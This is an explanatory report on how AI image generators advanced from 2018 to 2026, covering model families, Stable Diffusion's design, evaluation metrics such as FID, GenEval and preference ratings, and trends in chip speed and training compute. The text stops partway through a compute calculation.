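# Why AI image generators improved so fast after 2019: hardware, algorithms, data and combined models

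## What is an image generator, and what could have made it better?

An image generator is a computer program that produces new pictures, usually from a written description called a prompt. Almost all current ones are neural networks trained on millions or billions of existing images. In 2019 the best of them drew human faces, or single objects from a fixed list of categories. As of late 2026, commercial products draw whole scenes with readable lettering, and they change one detail of a picture when a user asks in ordinary words.

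One prompt shows how far image generators have come. In autumn 2026, TechRadar's *Puse a prueba el nuevo generador de imágenes Nano Banana 2.1* asked Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 for a photorealistic picture of a small Victorian greenhouse inside a glass snow globe during a thunderstorm, with realistic reflections, refraction and lighting. Both models produced the picture. ChatGPT's globe stood on a polished wooden base beside a rain-covered window, with lightning outside and plants and paths within. The reviewer thought the light was a little more natural in Google's version, and complained only that its table was wet although the scene seemed to be indoors.

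The leading systems of 2019 could not take a sentence like that as input. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) presented BigGAN, which drew objects and animals at up to 512 by 512 pixels. Its input was one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a research collection of photographs, plus some random numbers to vary the result. ImageNet has a greenhouse category, so BigGAN could draw a greenhouse, but the user had no way to ask for the snow globe or the storm. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) described StyleGAN, which produced faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and did not take a description as input.

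According to Zentralwerkstatt's *Ten Years of Image Synthesis* (2022), the StyleGAN series of 2018 to 2020 made the first generated images that people could not tell from photographs, at least for carefully prepared collections of portraits. Much of the progress since then has therefore been in the range of images that generators can make and the control users have over them, more than in the realism of any single face. The newest gain is in editing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), a user can replace a product, a background or a line of text over several rounds while keeping the rest of the picture the same. OpenAI reports in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its users now make 4 billion images a week.

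### How the networks work

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as random noise or a prompt in numerical form, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers, which can be the colour values of pixels. The multipliers are the network's parameters. StyleGAN's generator had 26 million of them. Qwen-Image, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2025, has about 20 billion in its image network alone, according to ICLR Blogposts' *From U-Nets to DiTs*.

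A training program sets these values automatically. It starts with random ones, runs examples through the network, and reduces the errors in the output to a single number, the loss. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. For Parti, a 2022 Google model, the developers ran 450,000 rounds with 8,192 images in each. Three families of image generator have been important to progress since 2019, and they differ mainly in what the loss measures.

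In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, an image generator's success is measured by a contest with a second network. The generator turns random noise into images, the second network tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) compared the two to counterfeiters and police in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. After training, only the generator is needed, and it makes a picture in one quick pass. But the contest has to stay balanced. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator that trains too long against an unchanging opponent may produce nearly the same image repeatedly. Four years later, Brock and colleagues still had to stop BigGAN's training early because at large scale it eventually collapsed.

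An autoregressive model treats a picture as a sequence and predicts each piece from those before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes one such model, Parti. One component, trained first, divides an image into a 32 by 32 grid and replaces each patch with the nearest entry in a visual vocabulary of 8,192 items, producing 1,024 "tokens" per image. A second network then learned to translate a caption into such tokens, and its loss was low when it gave the correct next token a high probability. The approach is attractive because it can draw on language researchers' methods and their experience with very large networks.

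A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Developers add random noise to a real image and train the network to predict that noise; the loss is the gap between the prediction and the actual noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, using the prompt as a guide each time, until an image is left. This is slower than using a GAN because a diffusion model needs many passes through the network and a GAN needs only one, a difference that *State of the Art on Diffusion Models for Visual Computing* (2023) also describes.

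Outsiders can't always tell which family a commercial product of 2026 belongs to. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes its image models as built on Gemini, the company's general-purpose language model. OpenAI charges for its image models' output by the token, which suggests, but does not prove, that the models have an autoregressive part. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026), OpenAI's model can search the web and plan a layout before it draws.

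### The possible causes

Chips may have become cheaper or faster, so the same budget buys more arithmetic. Developers may also have spent more, buying or renting more chips for longer. Both raise training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The finished model looks the same either way. The difference matters a good deal for forecasts, because a company can multiply its budget in a year but cannot cut the price of chips that quickly.

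Compute also matters when a finished model is in use. In *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, Willison (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-image-2 for a crowded puzzle picture with a raccoon somewhere holding a ham radio. At the default settings, Willison could find no raccoon. At high quality and 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, the picture included one and cost about 40 cents. Willison tried each setting only once, so this proves little. But OpenAI evidently thinks extra compute at this stage helps, since Images 2.6 has a separate control for how much planning the model does before it generates a scene, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

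Image generators can improve through more compute or through algorithmic progress, which means a change of method that reaches the same quality with less training compute, or better quality with the same compute. The two leading systems of 2018 illustrate the difference. Karras and colleagues mostly changed the design, reworking the generator but barely changing its size (26.2 million parameters, against 23.1 million in the older design). On their collection of faces, the FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images where lower is better, fell from 5.25 to 4.42. In one experiment for BigGAN, Brock and colleagues changed only the scale, giving an existing design eight times as many images in each training step. This raised the Inception Score, another automatic measure of quality, by 46%. The sizes of the two gains can't be compared because the scores and the pictures differ.

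Software counts as part of the methods. Parti's largest version, with 20 billion parameters, was too big to train comfortably with the usual approach of putting a full copy of the network on each chip. Yu and colleagues split its layers into 16 stages on different devices and scheduled the work so that the devices spent less time waiting for one another. Code like this doesn't change the pictures, but it puts more of the compute that was paid for to use.

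Training data can improve in size or in quality. For text-to-image models, higher quality often means better captions, because the text beside pictures on the web describes them poorly. One remedy is recaptioning, in which developers replace that text with descriptions written by another model. Parti's developers used an early form of this. For a collection of some 4 billion labelled images, they switched at random between the original labels and captions from a separate captioning model.

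The last cause is combining models. A model trained separately for another purpose can become a component of an image generator, guide it, or score its output. Parti, for example, made 16 images for each prompt, and a second model ranked them by how well they matched the text. In January 2021 a hobbyist programmer who goes by advadnoun combined BigGAN with CLIP, a model OpenAI had just published that scores how well an image and a caption match, and used CLIP's scores to steer BigGAN's output towards a sentence. BigGAN had been limited to fixed categories, but it could now take requests such as a black cat sleeping on top of a red clock, with no change to its parameters. *Painting with words* (jakedahn, 2023) calls the results a clear step towards legible scenes but often hard to make out.

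These causes overlap. A recaptioned dataset is better data, but it also depends on a borrowed model, and somebody else paid for the compute and data used to train that model.

### Stable Diffusion, part by part

Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released in August 2022, drew on all of them. Suppose a user types "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars", the sample prompt in the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the German university group behind the model. A text encoder turns the sentence into numbers. The developers took this encoder from CLIP and kept its parameters fixed. A diffusion network then starts from a small grid of random numbers and removes noise from it in steps, using the encoded sentence at each one. CompVis used 50 steps in its own evaluations. Finally, a decoder turns the cleaned grid into a picture.

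The small grid is a latent, a compressed numerical version of an image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) argued that diffusion on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation, much of it for detail that the eye doesn't notice. They therefore trained a compressor first and ran the diffusion on its output. A 512-by-512-pixel picture holds 786,432 numbers, while its latent holds 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. This algorithmic improvement reduced the computation needed. In August 2022, jakedahn ran the released model on a gaming computer whose graphics card had 8 gigabytes of memory and got a picture in about 50 seconds.

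Diffusion displaced GANs, but its network reused earlier designs, including part of a GAN. The network was a U-Net, which shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that the network also kept a type of building block from BigGAN.

The developers trained the model on LAION-2B, a collection of images and English captions from the web. In later rounds they kept only pictures that an automatic scorer rated as attractive and that probably had no watermark. This filtering improved the quality of the data and again relied on an existing model. Training used 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips on Amazon's cloud service, for a total of 150,000 chip-hours. That is about 24 days if every chip ran at once, and roughly $600,000 at $4 per chip-hour.

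These figures alone can't show how much of the astronaut image is due to each factor. The 150,000 hours leave out the compute OpenAI used to train CLIP, so counting only Stable Diffusion's own training understates the compute behind the model. CompVis said that, among other limits, the model could not render legible text and did badly on requests such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. By April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026), OpenAI was promising accurate scientific diagrams and text in multiple languages.

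### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

Most of the dates for 2021 to 2023 come from Zentralwerkstatt and jakedahn, and most of those for 2024 and 2025 from ICLR Blogposts.

- September 2018: BigGAN (DeepMind), a GAN that draws ImageNet's categories.
- December 2018: StyleGAN (Nvidia), a GAN that draws faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.
- January 2021: DALL-E (OpenAI), an autoregressive model that draws from a sentence; CLIP appears in the same month.
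- April 2021: VQGAN+CLIP, free notebooks in which CLIP guides an image generator.
- Mid-2021: OpenAI's paper *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*.
- December 2021: the latent diffusion paper by Rombach and colleagues.
- April 2022: DALL-E 2 (OpenAI), a diffusion model built around CLIP.
- May and June 2022: Imagen (diffusion) and Parti (autoregressive), both from Google.
- August 2022: Stable Diffusion, with parameters that anyone can download.
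- July 2023: Stable Diffusion XL, with a U-Net of 2.6 billion parameters.
- October 2023: DALL-E 3 (OpenAI), trained mostly on machine-written captions.
- June 2024: Stable Diffusion 3, which replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the network design behind language models.
- August 2024: FLUX.1, from former members of Stability AI, with a 12-billion-parameter generator.
- March 2025: OpenAI builds image generation into its language model GPT-4o.
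- August 2025: Qwen-Image (Alibaba), with a 20-billion-parameter generator.
- April 2026: ChatGPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI), which can plan a layout before drawing.
- September 2026: ChatGPT Images 2.5, with more reliable edits over several rounds.
- Autumn 2026: Nano Banana 2.1 (Google).
- November 2026: Images 2.6 (OpenAI), which is faster and also makes short animations.

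## How much have the images improved, and how is that measured?

Comparing dozens of models over seven years requires a numerical measure. Since 2017, research papers have usually used the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*. FID measures the distance between a collection of generated images and a collection of real ones, so a single picture has no FID.

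### How FID works

A researcher first generates a large number of images, usually 50,000 for ImageNet, and runs each one through Inception-v3, an older network that Google trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The researcher ignores the category and keeps the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before choosing it. These numbers, the picture's features, describe roughly which shapes, textures and objects it contains. The real images go through the same network. Each collection is now a cloud of points, and FID treats both clouds as bell-shaped (Gaussian) and measures how far apart they are:

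$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and the generated images, and the first part of the formula is the squared distance between those averages. $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are covariance matrices, tables of how much each feature varies across a collection and which features vary together. $\mathrm{Tr}$, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace part is zero when the features vary in the same way in both collections. A model can therefore score badly because its pictures are wrong on average (all slightly blurred, say) or because they vary too little, as when it keeps drawing the same few dogs.

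With only one feature, the formula simplifies to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the means contribute $(0-1)^2 = 1$ and the standard deviations contribute $(1-2)^2 = 1$, so the distance is 2. Two identical collections would score 0.

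### The scores from 2018 to 2025

The longest series of comparable FID scores is for models that generate images of ImageNet's categories at 256 by 256 pixels. Each score in the table comes from the paper that introduced the model. BigGAN and latent diffusion appeared in the previous section. The other models come from Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Peebles and Xie's *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* by Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *Representation Alignment for Generation* by Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), and *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* by Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025).

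| Year | Model | Family | FID, ImageNet 256×256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BigGAN-deep | GAN | 6.9 |
| 2021 | ADM, with upsampling | diffusion | 3.94 |
| 2021 | Latent diffusion | diffusion | 3.60 |
| 2022 | DiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 2.27 |
| 2024 | VAR | autoregressive | 1.73 |
| 2024 | SiT-XL/2 with REPA | diffusion | 1.42 |
| 2025 | DiT with RAE | diffusion | 1.13 |

The FID fell by 84% in seven years, and four-fifths of that fall came by the end of 2022. Below about 1.8, a lower FID on this test is weak evidence of more realistic pictures. Tian and colleagues also scored ImageNet's validation photographs, which are real pictures outside the training set, and got 1.78, so the best models since 2024 have scored closer to the training set than other real photographs do. This is probably because the models fit the statistics of the training set, which is also the reference for the score, and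 developers tune their settings on that score, not because the generated images are more realistic than photographs.

To test models that generate images from sentences, researchers used COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. The model generates an image for each of 30,000 captions, and FID compares these images with the photographs. "Zero-shot" means the developers did not train the model on COCO itself. These scores are also for images of 256 by 256 pixels and come from each model's own paper, including the Parti paper by Yu, Xu and colleagues.

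| Date | Model | Zero-shot FID, COCO 256×256 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | DALL-E | about 28 |
| December 2021 | GLIDE | 12.24 |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 10.39 |
| May 2022 | Imagen | 7.27 |
| June 2022 | Parti | 7.23 |

OpenAI gave DALL-E's score only as a point on a graph, so the figure of 28 is approximate. Even so, a fall from about 28 to 7 in 17 months is very fast. Scores in the two tables cannot be compared directly because the reference photographs and the number of samples differ, so Parti's 7.23 does not show that it matches BigGAN.

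### How much of a score is luck

Imagen's and Parti's FID scores differ by 0.04, or about 0.6%. Until recently it was hard to tell whether a gap that small was meaningful, because most papers train one model and report one score. To find out, Dufour, Efros and Pérez trained several hundred networks in *The FID Lottery* (2026). All were versions of SiT, a close relative of the diffusion models described earlier, and generated images of ImageNet categories at 256 by 256 pixels.

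The main experiment used 25 copies of one network, all trained with the same recipe except for the random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in a program. Each copy then generated ten sets of images, and the 250 FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.14 between sets of images from the same trained network and 3.2 times as large, at 0.44, when the network was retrained. Papers that do report an error bar usually base it on new images from one network, so they miss the larger variation that comes from retraining.

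Dufour and colleagues next varied one source of chance at a time. The random noise that the training program adds to images at every step mattered most (a standard deviation of 0.34), followed by the network's random starting parameters (0.29) and the order of the training images (0.22). Rounding differences between chips hardly mattered (0.05). The variation persisted with longer training and larger networks. Across four network sizes and 19 checkpoints, the standard deviation stayed between 0.7% and 2.1% of the score, with a median of 1.3%.

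They advise treating any gap below about 2% as inconclusive. They studied one family of models on one dataset, so the threshold may differ for Imagen and Parti, but the 0.6% gap between those two is well below it. The 67% fall from BigGAN to DiT is too large to be luck.

The most important result for explaining progress is that the luckiest copy of the largest network reached the same FID in 1 million training steps as the unluckiest did in 2 million. For the two smaller sizes, the unluckiest copy needed 1.25 times as many steps as the luckiest. So if a researcher trains one model with a new method and it learns 1.3 times as fast, the difference may be due only to a good seed.

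### Why FID and people can disagree

Stable Diffusion XL is the clearest case of FID failing to match human preference. Podell, English and colleagues reported in *SDXL* (2023) that it had a worse COCO FID than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, although people clearly preferred its pictures. Blind votes since then show the same preference. In the newest version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, SDXL has 677 points, compared with 548 for version 2.1 and 455 for version 1.5. By the formula explained below, SDXL should win 78% of votes against version 1.5.

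Part of the reason is that the two tests measure different things. A model gets a low FID by matching a collection of ordinary photographs, including the dull and badly framed ones. A person choosing between two pictures tends to pick the more attractive one, and cannot see whether the model would draw nearly the same thing next time. Guidance, a method of pushing each generation step towards the prompt, usually increases fidelity but reduces variety. Beyond a certain strength, more guidance can make each picture look better while making the collection's FID worse.

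The features FID uses are another weak point. Inception-v3 learned to recognise ImageNet's categories, so its features give a lot of weight to differences between dog breeds and probably little to a sixth finger or a misspelt sign. Dufour and colleagues also collect several older findings. Parmar and colleagues showed that differences in how programs resize or compress images can change FID as much as a claimed record does. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID without changing perceived quality, by matching the generated set's mix of ImageNet categories to that of the real images. Stein and colleagues found that FID underrates diffusion models compared with human raters.

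Stein and colleagues recommend features from DINOv2, a newer network trained on images without category labels. Most papers still report FID, largely because ten years of earlier results use it.

### Does the picture match the prompt?

FID does not use the prompt, so a model that always produced realistic dogs when asked for cats, and realistic cats when asked for dogs, could score very well.

CLIPScore fills this gap with CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images and captions. CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers and the caption into another. The cosine of the angle between the two lists is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the score as

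$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\text{image}, \text{caption}),\, 0)$$

so a cosine of 0.30 gives 0.75. Many papers leave out the 2.5 and report the cosine itself, which makes careless comparisons easy.

CLIPScore takes little compute and works for any sentence, but it inherits CLIP's weaknesses. CLIP is good at detecting that a picture contains a cube and a sphere, but much worse at detecting which is on top. Developers can also raise the score without improving the picture. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared a version of its model steered with CLIP to one steered without it. The CLIP-steered version got higher CLIP scores, but people preferred the other for both realism and fit to the caption. The GLIDE team suspected that steering had found pictures that CLIP scored too highly.

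*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a stricter and narrower test. It uses 553 short prompts that ask for things a program can check: one object, two objects, a number of objects, a colour, a position, or two objects with a different colour each. The program runs an object detector, a network that finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. If the prompt asks for three clocks, the program counts the clock boxes. If the prompt asks for a dog to the right of a bench, the program compares the positions of the two boxes. It uses CLIP to identify the colour of each object. A picture passes only if everything is right, and the overall score is the average pass rate across the six types of prompt.

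The first two rows below come from Ghosh and colleagues, and the last two from Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

| Year | Model | Counting | Colours | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 2025 | GPT Image 1 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
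| 2025 | Qwen-Image | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a single named object almost every time, but put two objects in the requested arrangement in only 4% of its attempts. Three years later, the best models got the arrangement right in about three-quarters of attempts, an improvement that FID does not measure.

GenEval has also become less reliable. The 2023 paper reported that the program agreed with human judges on 83% of images. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that the original benchmark's scores for recent models were off by as much as 17.7%, because the detector was less accurate on newer images. It concluded that the test had been saturated for some time. A small difference in scores, such as 0.84 versus 0.87, is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

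### Preference ratings

The remaining approach is to ask people. A website shows two pictures that different models made from the same prompt, hides the models' names, and records which picture the visitor prefers. A statistical fit then gives every model a rating that best explains all the votes at once. The scale comes from Elo, the rating system of chess, and only differences between ratings have a meaning:

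$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

For example, IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reported scores of 1,339 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and 1,254 for Google's Nano Banana 2 from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The difference is 85 points, and $10^{-85/400}$ is about 0.613, so the formula gives $1/1.613$, or about 62%. This means people should prefer OpenAI's picture in about 62 of 100 comparisons, which is a solid lead, and Google's in the other 38.

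According to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis now screens its evaluators, makes them look at both pictures for a minimum time, and shows them short hints about what the prompt is meant to test. The prompts, all in English, cover ten uses, from advertising to floor plans, and nine abilities, from lettering to human anatomy. The company fixes one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1,000 points and rates all others relative to it. The table shows some ratings from its newest list. The last column applies the formula above with DALL-E 3, a model from the middle of the period, as the opponent.

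| Year | Model | Rating | Expected wins against DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 455 | 14% |
| 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 542 | 21% |
| 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL | 677 | 36% |
| 2023 | DALL-E 3 | 776 | 50% |
| 2023 | Midjourney v6 | 874 | 64% |
| 2024 | FLUX.1 [pro] | 890 | 66% |
| 2025 | GPT Image 1 | 1,010 | 79% |
| 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | 1,100 | 87% |
| 2026 | GPT Image 2 | 1,171 | 91% |
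| 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1,195 | 92% |

The best rating rose by 332 points in less than two years, from DALL-E 2 to Midjourney v6, and by another 321 in the nearly three years after that. Midjourney v6 was in first place when the news item *Image Generators in the Arena* described the first version of this ranking, and it is now in 115th.

The apparent slowdown may be misleading because the ratings depend on the prompts. Artificial Analysis replaces some prompts every month and drops those on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. The old models therefore compete on tasks that suit the new ones, such as slides and app designs, which few people would have asked DALL-E 2 to make.

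For the same reason, a rating means little without its date. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rated GPT Image 2 at 1,339, and the newest rates it at 1,171. Its lead over Nano Banana 2 also shrank from about 85 points to 47, which a uniform shift of the scale would not cause. Its expected win rate against that model fell from 62% to 57%, although neither model's name had changed.

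Arena, a rival site where the public votes, shows a larger swing. Financial Express' *ChatGPT just killed bad text in AI images* reported 1,512 points for GPT Image 2 at its launch in April 2026, 242 ahead of Nano Banana 2. On 3 June, the overall ranking from Arena (2026) had OpenAI's best model, almost certainly the same one, at 1,384 and Google's best at 1,269. OpenAI's expected win rate against Google had dropped from 80% to 66% in about six weeks. One reason, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), is that the site updated the model's score on 5 May to reflect its full user base, so launch-week ratings deserve some distrust.

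### The leaders in late 2026

Since GPT Image 2, OpenAI has released Images 2.5 and Images 2.6, each in a faster version, Flare, and a more careful one, Sunburst. Images 2.6, from November, appears only in Arena's list because the newest models in Artificial Analysis' list date from September. The Arena scores below are for art prompts on 29 November, and the two columns have different zero points.

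| Model | Developer | Artificial Analysis, overall | Arena, art |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1,195 | 1,422 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | OpenAI | – | 1,418 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | OpenAI | 1,189 | 1,391 |
| MAI-Image-2.7 | Microsoft | – | 1,376 |
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 1,171 | 1,375 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Flare | OpenAI | – | 1,372 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | 1,148 | 1,333 |
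| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 1,153 | 1,331 |

The two Sunburst models are four points apart in Arena's ranking, so the higher-ranked one would be expected to win 50.6% of their matchups, which is practically a tie. Arena ran version 2.6 at its medium setting. OpenAI advertises the newer model mainly as 50% faster, so similar quality is unsurprising.

Rankings also change with the kind of picture. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered the general image ranking in 11th place with 1,296 points but was ninth in that week's art ranking with 1,307, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

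Models that anyone can download trail the leader. The best of them on Artificial Analysis' list, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, has 1,035 points and should win about 28% of votes against it. Price is a poor guide to quality. At the settings tested, a picture costs about 21 cents with GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst and about 1 cent with Meta's Muse Image, yet Muse Image should still win 38% of votes between the two.

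### Measuring the whole seven years

ImageNet FID comes closest to covering the period, with results from BigGAN in 2018 to the research models of 2025. It covers only one narrow task, drawing a known category at low resolution, and doesn't include the commercial products people use. It is good evidence that methods for this task improved a great deal up to about 2022, but it doesn't measure whether a model follows instructions or spells correctly.

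COCO FID measures the first 17 months of progress in generating images from text, but the SDXL result is a good reason not to use it for later models. GenEval shows the improvement in counting and arranging objects between 2022 and 2025, but a model near the top of its scale has little room to raise its score. Preference ratings come closest to measuring what users care about and extend to the present, but the oldest models in the list date from 2022, and BigGAN cannot be added because it does not accept text prompts.

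These measures can't be joined into one curve, with FID for the early years and ratings for the later ones, because they moved in opposite directions from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL. A claim that images are ten times better than in 2019 therefore has no agreed unit. The tables also have no number for the change from 1,000 fixed categories to any sentence a user can write.

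## How much more computing power went into image models, and why?

Training compute is easier to measure than image quality, at least when developers report which chips they used and for how long. It can rise because chips get faster, operations get cheaper or budgets grow. People often confuse these causes because a new chip tends to be both faster and more expensive.

Better hardware let Alibaba train Z-Image, released in November 2025, with more than six times as much computation as Stable Diffusion used in 2022, for about the same money. At rental prices, training cost about $628,000 for Z-Image and about $600,000 for Stable Diffusion. Up to 2022, though, bigger budgets added far more computation than better chips did.

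### Faster chips

Developers train image models mostly on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPU chips. The speeds below come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models and chips. They are theoretical maximums, in trillions of operations per second.

| Year | Chip | 32-bit numbers | 16-bit numbers, fastest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Nvidia V100 | 16 | 125 |
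| 2018 | Google TPU v3 | – | 120 |
| 2020 | Nvidia A100 | 19 | 310 |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 | 67 | 990 |
| 2023 | Nvidia H800 | 59 | 990 |
| 2024 | Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 62 | 2,200 |
| 2025 | Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 80 | 2,500 |

The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. From the V100 to the B300, 16-bit speed rose 20-fold in eight years, or about 45% a year.

Estimates of the longer trend in GPU speed differ. Epoch AI finds growth of 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds a doubling every 1.43 years, or about 62% a year. Much of the gap comes from how they treat tensor cores, special units for AI arithmetic that Nvidia introduced with the V100. Epoch AI counts them as an improvement on top of the trend, while Del Sozzo and colleagues include them in it. They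 estimate that 16-bit hardware and tensor cores together raised speed roughly tenfold.

Memory capacity grew more slowly than computing speed. Nvidia sold the V100 with 16 or 32 gigabytes, the A100 with 40 or 80, and the standard H100 with 80. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports that memory capacity doubles about every 4 years and speed about every 2.3. The rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory has also lagged, so its arithmetic units can easily sit idle until the data arrives.

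### Software that keeps the chips busy

To use tensor cores, a training program has to store most of its numbers in 16 binary digits, or bits, instead of 32. This halves the memory they need but rounds them more coarsely, so the tiny adjustments that training makes to each parameter can be lost. The usual solution, called mixed precision, is to multiply in 16 bits but add up the results and keep the master copy of the parameters in 32.

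Developers were slow to adopt lower-precision arithmetic. According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, models from before 2019 typically used 32-bit numbers, although the V100 had been on sale since 2017. Developers who switched to lower precision could get up to eight times the peak speed from V100s they already had. Some of the extra compute after 2019 therefore probably came from software making better use of existing chips.

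In an operation called attention, a transformer compares every piece of a picture with every other piece. A picture of 4,096 pieces needs a table of about 16.8 million comparisons, and doubling the picture's width and height makes the table 16 times as large. A simple program writes the whole table to the chip's main memory and reads it back, which takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention, a method from 2022, avoids storing the whole table by working through it in blocks that fit in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. The result is the same apart from rounding. Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) reports that the model's fast version needs FlashAttention-3, along with software that optimises the code, to draw a picture in under a second on an H800 chip.

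The Z-Image team also grouped training images of similar size into the same batches. Otherwise, the program would have to pad the smaller images with blanks to match the larger ones, and the chips would waste time processing the blanks.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It has not risen steadily as software improved, because each new chip is harder to keep busy. Meta reached 38–43% on H100s when it trained its language model Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports 26% on newer Blackwell chips for a model that generates images and video. The figure rises to 33% if it includes the work of recomputing intermediate results that the program had discarded to save memory.

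The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a language model used only 21% of the peak speed of B300s. At that rate a B300 does about 470 trillion useful operations a second, compared with about 400 trillion for an H100 at 40% of its peak. That is a gain of about 20%, while peak speed more than doubled, although the networks differ, so the gap isn't due to the chips alone.

### What an operation costs

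A faster chip lowers the cost of training only if its price rises by less than its speed. The H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as the A100 in 16-bit calculations, but in early 2023 it cost about two and a half times as much. By Epoch AI's estimates, a dollar spent on H100s therefore bought only about 27% more performance than one spent on A100s.

The GB200, a Blackwell chip, improved on this, with about eight times the speed of the A100 and about 2.7 times the performance per dollar. The average performance per dollar of all AI chips sold rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Almost all of that gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Blackwell. Before then, the rate was about 6% a year. Epoch AI puts the rate for leading chips over a longer period at about 30% a year.

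Google gets more computing power for its money because it designs its own chips. In 2025, its TPU v6e offered nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar. Epoch AI based this figure on what Google pays its manufacturing partners; an outside customer would also pay Google's profit margin.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

Developers more often report hours of chip time than FLOP. The conversion is

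$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chip-hours} \times 3{,}600 \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For Stable Diffusion 1, with 150,000 hours on A100s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, this gives

$$150{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (3.1 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.30 \approx 5.0 \times 10^{22}$$

For Z-Image, with 314,000 hours on H800s and an assumed 40%, it gives

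$$314{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (9.9 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{23}$$

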